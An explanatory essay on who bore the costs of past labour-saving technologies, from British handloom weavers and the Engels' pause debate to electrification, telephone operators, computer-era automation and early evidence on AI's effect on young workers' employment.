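To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into fabric. Machines transformed spinning first. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s. A machine called the mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered versions cut it to 300 by about 1795. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of British output in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13.

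Automating spinning sharply raised demand for handloom weavers, because people still had to weave the cheap yarn by hand. Weavers mostly worked at home, at their own pace, and in the best years before 1800 a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

Weavers' average weekly earnings then fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, a loss of more than half their income after allowing for prices. Cotton factory workers' weekly earnings stayed at about 120 pence, which bought roughly a tenth less than before. Average real pay across the industry fell by about half while the industry boomed. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

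These figures are imperfect. Employers paid weavers by the piece, so incomes varied widely, and weavers who were petitioning Parliament had a reason to exaggerate their poverty. But observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline, and it appears with either of the two leading price indices.

The power loom, a weaving machine that factories began to adopt in the 1810s, is the usual explanation for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but it can't account for the whole fall before 1820. Piece rates had been dropping since about 1800, and Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. By 1820 it had about 14,000, but factories employed 11,000 weavers while 240,000 people still wove by hand. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, denies that machinery caused the weavers' distress during the Napoleonic Wars. It argues that handloom weaving became so cheap that manufacturers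 saw little point in buying power looms. Weaving was also easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, which must have pushed down what each could charge.

The power loom's role in the later decline of handloom weaving is much clearer. By the mid-1820s it worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell to 75 pence by 1830, and by 1850 only about 40,000 of them were left.

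By 1820 a factory job paid about a quarter more than handloom weaving, but few weavers took one. Factories weren't growing fast enough to absorb them, and owners preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence. The historian E. P. Thompson, whose work Acemoglu and Johnson draw on, argued that weavers resisted the factories until poverty left them no choice. At home they had decided when to work and eat, and families had talked and sung at the loom. Wage figures do not measure the loss of that way of life, or the epidemics in the crowded cities where factory workers lived.

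In 1808 the weavers asked Parliament for a legal minimum wage, and *The Industrial Revolution* records that many employers were willing to support one. Parliament did not grant it, and members were still investigating the weavers' distress in 1835, when most of the damage was done. The question of who bore the costs reached the agenda several times, but the weavers still received no compensation beyond ordinary poor relief.

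### The hand spinners

The spinning machines that enriched the weavers had destroyed hand spinning as an occupation. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians John and Barbara Hammond, who wrote in 1919 that the growth of trade soon absorbed any labour that spinning machinery displaced. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, disputes this. He estimates that around 1770 hand spinning of wool, flax and cotton employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of Britain's population. Nearly all were women, many of whom spun in the months when farms had no work for them.

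Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women almost everywhere. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes, and 1,563 replied. About a third said that women had little or only irregular work, and another 14 per cent said that women had none. Schneider compared the places that appear in both sources. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning in Young's time. None did by the 1830s, when half reported little or irregular work for women.

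The new factories could not have replaced all the lost work. In 1851, factory spinning still employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Some women must have found other work, and Schneider cannot say how many did not, but his evidence is good reason to doubt that spinning machines were painless. As early as 1780, a booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers.

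### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, was at first optimistic about machines. In 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him arguing that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo replied that no new machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man". In 1819, as a new member of Parliament, he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour.

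Two years later Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that his opinions on machinery had "undergone a considerable change". In a letter of June 1821 he went further and said that if machinery could do all the work that people did, there would be no demand for labour. Korinek and Amodei make much the same argument about highly capable AI.

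Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. He sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief and heard much about workers who could not live on their wages. In August 1819, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, soldiers broke up a demonstration for political reform in Manchester. Perhaps 60,000 people had gathered there, and many handloom weavers were among the discontented. Since Ricardo had already rejected Barton's theoretical argument in 1817, it is plausible that events persuaded him, but this is an inference, and no historian has found a moment when he changed his view. Joel Mokyr and other economic historians also read the chapter more mildly, arguing that Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually raise the demand for labour.

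### Engels' pause

The weavers and spinners were a minority, and most other workers could have gained even while these two groups lost. Historians test this by comparing output per worker with the real wage, which is pay adjusted for prices.

*Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares the most widely used series for output per worker and real wages in Britain. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1845 accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. On Allen's figures, the labour share fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the profit share more than doubled.

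Allen thinks this resulted from the way the economy grew, not from wars or bad harvests. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Owners invested much of that profit in more machines and buildings. By mid-century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. If Allen is right, taxing profits heavily in 1810 might have slowed the growth that later raised wages. This is the best historical argument for delaying redistribution, but it depends on his model's assumption that people save out of profits and rents, not wages. A tax that funded investment would have had a different effect.

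#### Why the price index matters

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output. Crafts first corrected Allen's 46 per cent to 39 per cent, and the newer data gave almost the same figure. He also pointed out that real wages rose by 18 per cent, not 12, if Allen's own index of living costs replaced the older one. The gap between output and wages was therefore smaller than Allen had reported, but it remained.

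Crafts's larger point concerns the labour share, which is

labour share = (money wage × workers) ÷ (price of output × quantity of output).

The labour share equals the wage divided by the price of output, all divided by output per worker. Tracking it therefore means adjusting wages by the price of what workers make, while tracking living standards means adjusting wages by the price of what workers buy. Allen's main calculation used living costs for both purposes.

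The price of what workers make can move very differently from the price of what they buy. Suppose a worker makes 100 yards of cloth a year, which sells for 1 a yard, and receives 60. Later she makes 150 yards, but the price has fallen to 0.8, so the cloth brings in 120 and she receives 72. Her output has risen by 50 per cent. If food and rent cost the same as before, and she spends little on cloth, her living standard has risen by only about 20 per cent. She still receives 60 per cent of the income, so her employer's share has not grown, and much of the gain has gone to people who buy cloth at the lower price.

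British cotton cloth became much cheaper, and foreigners bought a great deal of it. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by more than 40 per cent relative to the price of imports. By 1840, output per worker was 44 per cent above its 1770 level, while wages had risen by 27 per cent relative to living costs and by 40 per cent relative to the price of output.

The table compares the resulting estimates of how British national income was divided, in per cent.

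| Year | Labour, Allen | Labour, Crafts | Profits, Allen | Profits, Crafts | Land rents, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 18.3 |
| 1840 | 49.0 | 59.2 | 38.5 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 31.3 | 8.5 |

In Crafts's version, profits grew at the expense of landowners, and the labour share rose slightly. He took the 1800 figure and the land rents from Allen, so their whole disagreement comes from how they track wages and output after 1800.

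Allen had anticipated the objection and checked his result using money values, which need no price index. The labour share still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But that check relied on older estimates of national income, which Crafts's data have since replaced. In later work that also points towards Crafts, Allen used contemporary tables of what each social class earned and put the labour share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. The case for a long fall in the labour share after 1800 now looks weak, though there is a stronger case that living standards lagged behind output until about 1840.

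#### Little growth to share

Crafts's figures also show that output per worker rose by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the 60 years after 1770, so wages could not have risen quickly even if workers had received all the gains. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its largest effect came between 1850 and 1870, almost a century after James Watt patented his engine.

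Crafts concludes that early industrial Britain is not an example of a technology rapidly raising output at workers' expense. This weakens one common warning about AI but does not show that AI will be harmless. If AI makes output grow several times faster than it did in 1800, we can learn little from early industrial Britain about how the gains will be divided.

Population growth offers another explanation for slow wages. England had about 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, argue that this increase held wages down, and that capital owners' taking most of the gains did not. The simplest version of their model is

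W = (1 − α) × A × (Z ÷ L)^α,

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α measures how much production depends on land. More workers on the same land means that each additional worker adds less. If α is one half, doubling the number of workers cuts the wage by 29 per cent unless productivity rises. Bouscasse and his colleagues estimate that α fell by roughly half between 1760 and 1860, as coal and steam freed production from its dependence on land.

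Crafts reaches a similar view using a different method. He calculates that population growth as fast as that of 1770–1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Real wages instead rose by about 12 per cent in 1770–1820, a good result by comparison. However, Bouscasse and colleagues' model assumes that employers pay workers the value of what an additional worker produces, so it cannot be used to test whether employers used their greater bargaining power to pay less than that, which is part of Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation.

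#### Estimates that show faster wage growth

Other researchers doubt that average pay stagnated at all. Crafts reports that real wages rose between 1780 and 1840 by 46.5 per cent in economic historian Gregory Clark's series and by 35 per cent in Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's. On Clark's figures, pay grew faster than output per worker.

Clark and the pessimists largely agree about money wages, so their dispute is mostly about prices, especially the price of bread. Clark estimated it from the price of wheat because he suspected the quality of loaves had changed. Allen used the recorded price of a standard loaf of legally defined quality. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, partly because Clark offered no direct evidence that bread had got worse. Recorded prices seem the safer choice, but the national result depends heavily on that choice. Between 1815 and 1851 real wages rose by 51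 per cent on Clark's index and by 25 per cent on Allen's.

Humphries and Weisdorf (2016), in *Unreal Wages?*, challenged a different assumption, that labourers worked 250 days a year. Most historians knew only daily wages, so they multiplied them by 250 to estimate annual income. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected more than 5,500 payments to unskilled men hired by the year. These men's real incomes rose steadily from the seventeenth century and followed output per person fairly closely, so they show little sign of Engels' pause.

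If men hired by the day earned as much in a year as men on annual contracts, they must have worked about 325 days a year by the industrial period. Part of the long rise in yearly income therefore came from giving up days of rest, so the rise was not simply workers' share of technological progress. The method also assumes that workers moved freely between the two kinds of contract, and it relies on an estimate of the value of their food and lodging.

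The series covers only men in work, so it also misses the income families lost when hand spinning disappeared. A household could have become poorer while the husband's wage rose. None of the British series includes the enslaved people in the American South who grew much of the cotton and whose forced labour intensified as the industry expanded.

### What the dispute means for claims about AI

Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, argues that critics of AI are using bad history. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, he calls the claim that workers waited 50 years for higher wages "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". He cites research showing that labour's share of income changed little between 1820 and 1870, and blames slow progress on war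 debts, poor harvests and low productivity growth. He adds that competition forced firms with new machines to cut prices, so owners could not keep the gains for long.

Atkinson is right that workers' wait for gains is contested, and Crafts's work supports him on the labour share and productivity. But Atkinson goes too far when he suggests the story may be simply wrong, because on Allen's and Crafts's figures living standards lagged behind output for decades. He also cites an article that found large gains for workers after 1820. The best-known estimate of that kind, from 1983, showed real wages nearly doubling between 1820 and 1850, but in 1998 the economic historian Charles Feinstein used more detailed price data and found much slower growth.

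Most importantly, Atkinson's argument is about the average worker, and the labour share can hold steady while one trade collapses and another expands. Crafts, who rejects the idea of a large shift from labour to capital, still calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating" and gives the handloom weavers as his main example. He also mentions farm labourers who lost their winter earnings to threshing machines and rioted in 1830–32.

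### Why pay eventually rose

Historians broadly agree that real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of the later sharing of gains to new tasks. Railways and heavy industry needed people to design, repair and maintain equipment and to keep records. American methods of standardising parts made less skilled workers more productive. Acemoglu and Johnson think this work became widespread after about 1850, but Crafts sees signs of it earlier. As new kinds of work appeared, lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846.

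Acemoglu and Johnson also credit political power. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law kept workers from bargaining together. As more men gained the vote and unions gained legal rights, workers could press for higher pay, shorter hours and limits on child labour. These changes probably helped sustain wage growth, but they can't explain how it began, because most working men in towns did not get the vote until 1867, about 30 years after wages started to rise.

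Allen's explanation, that investment eventually caught up with technology, fits the timing better, but it is hard to separate from the other explanations because capital, new kinds of work and workers' rights all expanded in the same decades. Whatever the cause, the improvement came too late for many of the workers who had borne the losses. A weaver who was 25 in 1806, when his pay began its long fall, would have been almost 60 by 1840.

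## Who gained and who lost from electricity and computers?

Historians of the British weavers must rely on scattered wage records, but by the time electricity and computers spread through the United States, officials were counting factories, jobs and, later, incomes. Economists can therefore compare places that adopted a technology early with similar places that adopted it late, and sometimes follow the people whose jobs disappeared. Electricity and computers are also general-purpose technologies, as many economists expect AI to be.

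### Electric power in factories

Electricity supplied less than a tenth of the power used in American manufacturing in 1900 and almost four-fifths by 1930. In older factories, a steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines through shafts and belts. With electric wiring, owners could give each machine its own motor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials no longer had to travel back and forth across the building, so factories needed fewer labourers to carry them. According to a 1934 estimate, this carrying and handling had made up more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

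Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, studied how electrification affected workers in North Carolina, using the state's reports on individual factories published between 1905 and 1926. He followed 714 cotton mills over time, comparing each with its own earlier record. In other industries he mostly compared electrified factories with similar ones that still used steam or water. Factories that electrified produced more per worker and paid higher average wages. The best-paid workers gained the most, and labour's share of output fell.

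Better-run factories may have chosen to electrify first, though Damron's comparisons remove some of that bias. The records also can't show what happened to a labourer whose carrying job disappeared. If a factory dismissed its lowest-paid workers, its average wage would go up even if nobody got a raise.

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used census figures for industries in large American cities from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had an advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power. Fiszbein and colleagues measured how far these industries pulled ahead of others in counties within 70 kilometres of a plant, and compared that gap with the one in counties farther away. By 1920, being near a plant had added about 10 per cent to the productivity growth of an industry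 that used a lot of power, relative to one that used little. Electricity created more manufacturing jobs than it destroyed, but on balance the new jobs paid less. As in North Carolina, the labour share fell, at least at first.

The two studies differ on which workers electricity replaced. Damron's results suggest that it replaced unskilled labour. Fiszbein and colleagues found that the share of skilled craftsmen fell and the share of low-skilled workers rose. Their figures are averages for whole industries in whole counties, so they cannot show whether the craftsmen took worse jobs or moved elsewhere.

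Firm size also mattered. Output and employment both grew where firms were small, but where firms were large, productivity rose without a rise in employment. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less pressure to cut prices, so they kept more of the savings from cheaper power as profit. The employment pattern fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The most discouraging result comes from the concrete industry during the Great Depression. Morin, an economist who also worked on the Gaggl study described below, compared places that relied on coal power to different degrees to isolate the effect of cheaper electricity. Firms bought more electrical equipment and needed fewer workers, but they didn't produce more concrete. The effect was stronger where the Depression was worse. One industry during the Depression is a poor guide to electrification as a whole, but the result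 illustrates that higher productivity helps workers only if someone buys the extra output.

#### From farm work to factory work

Electricity also changed what people did for a living. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020) combines maps of high-voltage power lines with census records of men's jobs in 2,932 counties between 1910 and 1940. Counties that were already industrialising might have attracted power lines, which would exaggerate electricity's effect, so Gaggl and colleagues relied on the part of the grid's growth that they could predict from nearby rivers and slopes suitable for hydroelectric dams.

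They estimate that electrification raised the share of men working as operatives, who mostly ran machines in factories, by 3.5 percentage points in the average county and lowered the share of farmers by 2.9 points. These changes account for about half of the national rise in operatives and a quarter of the fall in farmers. Many of the new factory jobs were in counties that had been mainly agricultural, so some men could change occupation without moving far.

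The study has no results on pay, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940. It also leaves out women and does not follow individual men. The farming share would fall whether farmers took better-paid factory jobs, lost their farms, or retired and their sons chose factory work.

### Public loans for farms

Private utilities and manufacturers had electrified the cities with little federal help. Farms were much less profitable to connect, and only about 10 per cent had electricity in 1930. Gaggl and colleagues cite one government programme that by 1940 had built 267,846 miles of line to serve 674,495 customers, or about two and a half per mile.

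The Rural Electrification Administration, a federal agency founded in 1935, made low-interest loans to cooperatives that built power lines and helped farmers wire their homes. The number of electrified farm homes doubled within five years. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) compares changes during the 1930s in counties where the loans went with changes in other counties. The loans raised crop output and helped prevent a fall in land values, but had much smaller effects outside farming. The study covers only a few years of a severe depression, when many other federal programmes were also starting, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the loans.

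Farm families gained mainly in their daily lives. They could use refrigerators, and electric pumps spared them from drawing water by hand. Gaggl and colleagues summarise later research which found that electricity made farm life more comfortable but did not raise farm incomes or wages. Higher land values helped farmers who owned their land but may have done little for tenants, who ran about two in five American farms in 1930.

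This history supports part of Altman and Pachocki's story about electricity in a rural town. Access did transform ordinary life, but much of the progress on farms after 1935 depended on government loans where private companies saw little profit.

#### OpenAI's figures for the century

Altman and Pachocki's figure of about 23 years for the increase in lifespan is right if they are counting from 1920. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 54 that year to about 77 in 2000.

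Altman and Pachocki's figure of 50 per cent for income growth is too low for household incomes as well as for output per person. Average income after tax roughly quadrupled between 1929 and 2000, and median family income more than doubled between 1947, when the official series begins, and 2000. The mistake weakens their own case, because the century was much more prosperous than they say.

How much of this prosperity came from electricity is less certain. Damron cites studies that credit it with a quarter to half of American manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s. Nobody has a comparable figure for the whole economy over the century.

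### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Operators at early telephone exchanges connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Around 1920, this was one of the most common jobs for American women, and the telephone company AT&T was the country's largest employer. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began adopting it on a large scale only in the late 1910s, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) recount in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. By 1940, more than half of the network was served by automatic exchanges, which let customers dial local calls themselves.

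Smaller cities usually changed over all at once, and similar cities did so years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to study both women who were already operators and younger women who reached working age after the jobs had gone.

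#### Women already working as operators

Following women across censuses is hard because many changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find the same women ten years later. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that did not, and compared both with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

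Ten years later, women in the cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators in the telephone industry, which cut the number who would otherwise have stayed in the job by about a third. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked tended to be in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have had, and were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

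These pay figures are rough because they are based on what women in each occupation typically earned in 1940, so they miss pay cuts for women who kept the same job title. A census every ten years also misses periods of unemployment. In 1933 the US Department of Labor reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 51 had found work, but many had been unemployed for a time and were earning less.

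#### Young women who never became operators

The number of young telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent as soon as a city switched to automatic dialling. Because young women often did the job for only a few years, the change may have closed off an early job for 10 to 15 per cent of some age groups. But Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in young women's overall employment. More became secretaries and typists, for similar pay, and more worked in restaurants, for lower pay. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers were finding new uses for workers.

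Feigenbaum and Gross's best estimate is that young women's employment did not change, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The lost operator jobs had employed only about 0.7 per cent of young women, so the employment rate alone cannot rule out a fall as large as the number of jobs lost. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes it more likely that most of these women found other work. The effect on wages is harder to judge, since the data can't rule out a rise or fall of 10 per cent. In the cities where the Depression hit hardest, employment fell after the switch.

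The harm from the automation is visible only in the records of the women who already had the jobs, so someone who looked only at young women's employment would conclude that there had been little. This is a good reason to distrust George's argument about travel agents, which relied on the share of the whole population in work.

Telephone customers did not see an obvious gain either. AT&T often used its spending on the new equipment to justify asking regulators for higher rates. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Automation did let the network keep growing. Manual exchanges were becoming bottlenecks because the number of possible connections rose much faster than the number of customers. Without automation, rates might have risen even more.

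Telephone operators were comparable in number to workers in some occupations now exposed to AI. Feigenbaum and Gross calculated that telephone operation employed 1.9 per cent of working women in 1920, and that customer service representatives made up 1.7 per cent of all American workers in 2017. But secretarial work, which the new switches could not automate, was growing quickly in the 1920s. Amodei doubts that AI will leave displaced workers a similar alternative.

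### Why incomes became more equal

American incomes became much more equal in the 1940s and stayed that way for about three decades. Using tax records, the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez found that the richest tenth received about 45 per cent of income before the Second World War and about a third after it. Optimists about AI could take this as evidence that the gains from a new technology eventually spread.

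Electricity is unlikely to have reduced income inequality by itself. Factories had mostly switched to electric power by 1930, when incomes were still very unequal, and most of the fall in inequality came within a few years during the war. The studies of factories also suggest that electricity initially reduced labour's share and, in North Carolina, widened differences in pay. Still, it probably helped make greater equality possible by increasing output and creating many semi-skilled factory jobs.

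Schooling is part of the explanation. Fewer than one in ten young Americans finished high school in 1910, but about half did by 1940. In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that technology kept raising the demand for educated workers throughout the century, so what happened to their pay depended on how quickly schools supplied more of them. In the simplest version,

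growth of the education premium = (growth of demand − growth of supply) ÷ σ,

where the premium is the extra pay that educated workers get, demand and supply are for educated workers relative to others, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other. Suppose demand grows by 3 per cent a year and σ is 1.5. If supply grows by 4 per cent, the premium falls by about 0.7 per cent a year. If supply grows by only 2 per cent, the premium rises by the same amount. This fits the broad pattern of the century well, but economists usually infer demand from the premium itself, so other influences on pay can look like changes in technology.

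Unions also affected who gained. Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu used opinion polls covering almost a million households since 1936 to find out who belonged to unions. In the middle of the century, union households were less educated than others, yet they earned roughly 10 to 20 per cent more than similar non-union households. Farber and his colleagues concluded that unions explain a significant share of the fall in inequality between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s. The exact share is uncertain because that period also included wartime government wage controls and very low unemployment.

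The top rate of federal income tax rose from 25 per cent in the late 1920s to 94 per cent in 1944. High rates reduced rich people's after-tax incomes and may have discouraged companies from offering very high salaries. But they cannot easily explain why the pay of ordinary skilled and unskilled workers also became more equal.

No study neatly separates the effects of these causes, partly because they reinforced one another. But the evidence suggests that schooling, unions and wartime policy did more to equalise incomes directly than electricity did. After 1980 these forces weakened or reversed. The supply of graduates grew more slowly, union membership shrank, and the top tax rate had fallen to 28 per cent by 1988.

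### Computers, automation and wages

Since 1980, pay for American college graduates has risen substantially, while pay for men who did not finish high school has fallen after adjusting for inflation. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021; final version 2022) asked how much of this rise in inequality came from automation displacing workers from tasks.

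They divided workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States. They then estimated how much work each group had lost to automation. The supplement to the 2022 version gives a formula that multiplies three numbers for each industry and adds up the results:

- the share of the group's wages that came from the industry
- how concentrated the group was in routine jobs there, compared with the industry's average worker
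- the percentage fall in the industry's labour share.

Suppose one group earned half its wages in car factories and was 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs there as the average worker. If the industry's labour share fell by 20 per cent, the group's task displacement would be 0.5 × 1.5 × 20, or 15 per cent. For a second group that earned a tenth of its wages there and was half as concentrated in routine jobs as average, it would be only 1 per cent.

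Groups with more displacement had slower wage growth. In Robohub's account of the study, Acemoglu says displacement alone explains "50 to 70 percent" of the changes in inequality between groups from 1980 to about 2016. This estimate does not cover the fortunes of company owners or differences within a group, such as the gap between two male graduates of the same age.

The main weakness, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1947 to 2017, is that growing market power can also reduce an industry's labour share and so be mistaken for displacement. They addressed this by also running a version that used only the part of the fall in labour share they could link to automation. Other changes could still have affected the same workers, such as the decline of unions in many of the industries that automated.

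Acemoglu and Restrepo also conclude that automation caused these large changes in pay but raised productivity only modestly. If they are right, much of that automation was the "so-so" kind they had described in 2019. This makes compensating the workers who lost harder, because there is less extra output to pay for it.

#### New kinds of work

In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and three colleagues matched job titles added to official lists of occupations since 1940 with census records and patents. They found that most Americans now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940. New kinds of work appeared more often where inventions complemented what workers produced, and less often where inventions automated tasks.

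The kind of new work also changed. From 1940 to 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, it has been mainly in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. This helps explain why earlier technologies gave many people without degrees a way into the middle class, and computers gave fewer.

A new title is an imperfect sign of new work, since employers sometimes rename an old job.

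### What happens to people who lose their jobs

In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) studied why workers who lose their jobs often earn less for years afterwards. They used nearly all online job advertisements in the United States to estimate how quickly the skills required in each occupation had changed. They attribute 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change.

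For example, a bookkeeper may lose her job when her employer closes and then find that new bookkeeping jobs require software she has never used. She takes a lower-paid job that she is still qualified to do. In their summary of the research, Braxton and Taska confirm that the results came mainly from workers who left the most exposed occupations. They think retraining during unemployment may help, but their evidence that skills are the problem does not show that any particular training programme works. The 45 per cent concerns how much people's earnings fell after they lost a job for any reason, not the share of job losses caused by technology.

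Technology can reduce the pay of experienced workers even when it benefits their occupation as a whole. In the 2023 version of *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the wording of patents with job descriptions and linked the results to individual earnings records. Labour-saving inventions were followed by lower earnings for all kinds of workers. Inventions that made workers more productive increased employment and total wages in the occupation, but older and highly paid workers, whose expertise was in the old way of doing the job, still tended to lose earnings. The measure is indirect, because similar wording does not prove that an employer adopted an invention.

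Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs followed more than 20,000 Americans using surveys that span four decades. As the CHRO Association reports in *When tech replaces jobs*, workers displaced from shrinking, routine jobs took longer to find new work than people displaced from other fields, and their pay fell by over 3 per cent more. Over the next ten years, their earnings also grew more slowly than those of people who had never been displaced. This slower growth probably overstates the effect of technology, since losing a job for almost any reason can damage a career.

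These studies, like the evidence on telephone operators, show that the losses can last at least a decade. They provide less evidence on how many workers suffer them, and no study here shows that employers or governments made up the full loss. In the table comparing the cases, "Length of loss" is how long researchers could observe the loss, so it may have lasted longer.

| Case | Total gain | Main losers | Length of loss | What spread the gains |
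|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification, 1900–1940 | Large increases in output per worker | Craftsmen or unskilled labourers, depending on the study | Unknown, because nobody followed individual workers | More schooling, followed by unions and higher taxes |
| Rural electrification, from 1935 | Higher crop output and easier daily life | No large group identified; tenants may have gained less than landowners | Not applicable | Federal loans and local cooperatives |
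| Automatic telephone switching, 1920–1940 | A network that could keep growing, but no clear price cuts | Existing operators, especially those over 25 | At least 10 years | New office and restaurant jobs, mainly for younger women |
| Computers and other automation, since 1980 | Modest productivity gains, on Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate | Workers in routine jobs, especially those without degrees | More than 30 years for some groups; at least 10 for displaced individuals | New professional jobs for graduates, while unions and top tax rates declined |

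## Which workers are bearing the costs of AI so far?

So far, the clearest signs of harm are among people in their early twenties looking for work in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, though economists disagree about how much of this harm AI has caused. Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs. The pattern was closer to the reverse in the 1920s, when telephone operators lost jobs they already held but most of the young women who came after them found other work.

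### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could take over or speed up the work.

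Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had kept pace with the other occupations. That shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. About half of the current shortfall is a fall in jobs, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

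Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, so there is no sign of general job loss. But experience seems to protect graduates better than other workers. In occupations that employ few graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers aged about 30.

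The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Those already in these jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Their base pay also hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares. Most of the loss therefore fell on young people who didn't get a job in an exposed occupation.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a task or get help doing it themselves. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and the link was weaker for older workers. Young workers' employment did not fall in occupations where users mostly got help, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. This is what Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of displacement would predict.

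### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of about 18 percentage points in young people's employment growth between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. Interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, could have discouraged hiring, but the gap didn't change when the researchers accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. It fell to about 15 points when they accounted for remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners.

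Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. A tax change made programmers more expensive from 2022, because American firms could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they spent the money. Neither can explain most of the gap, which remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

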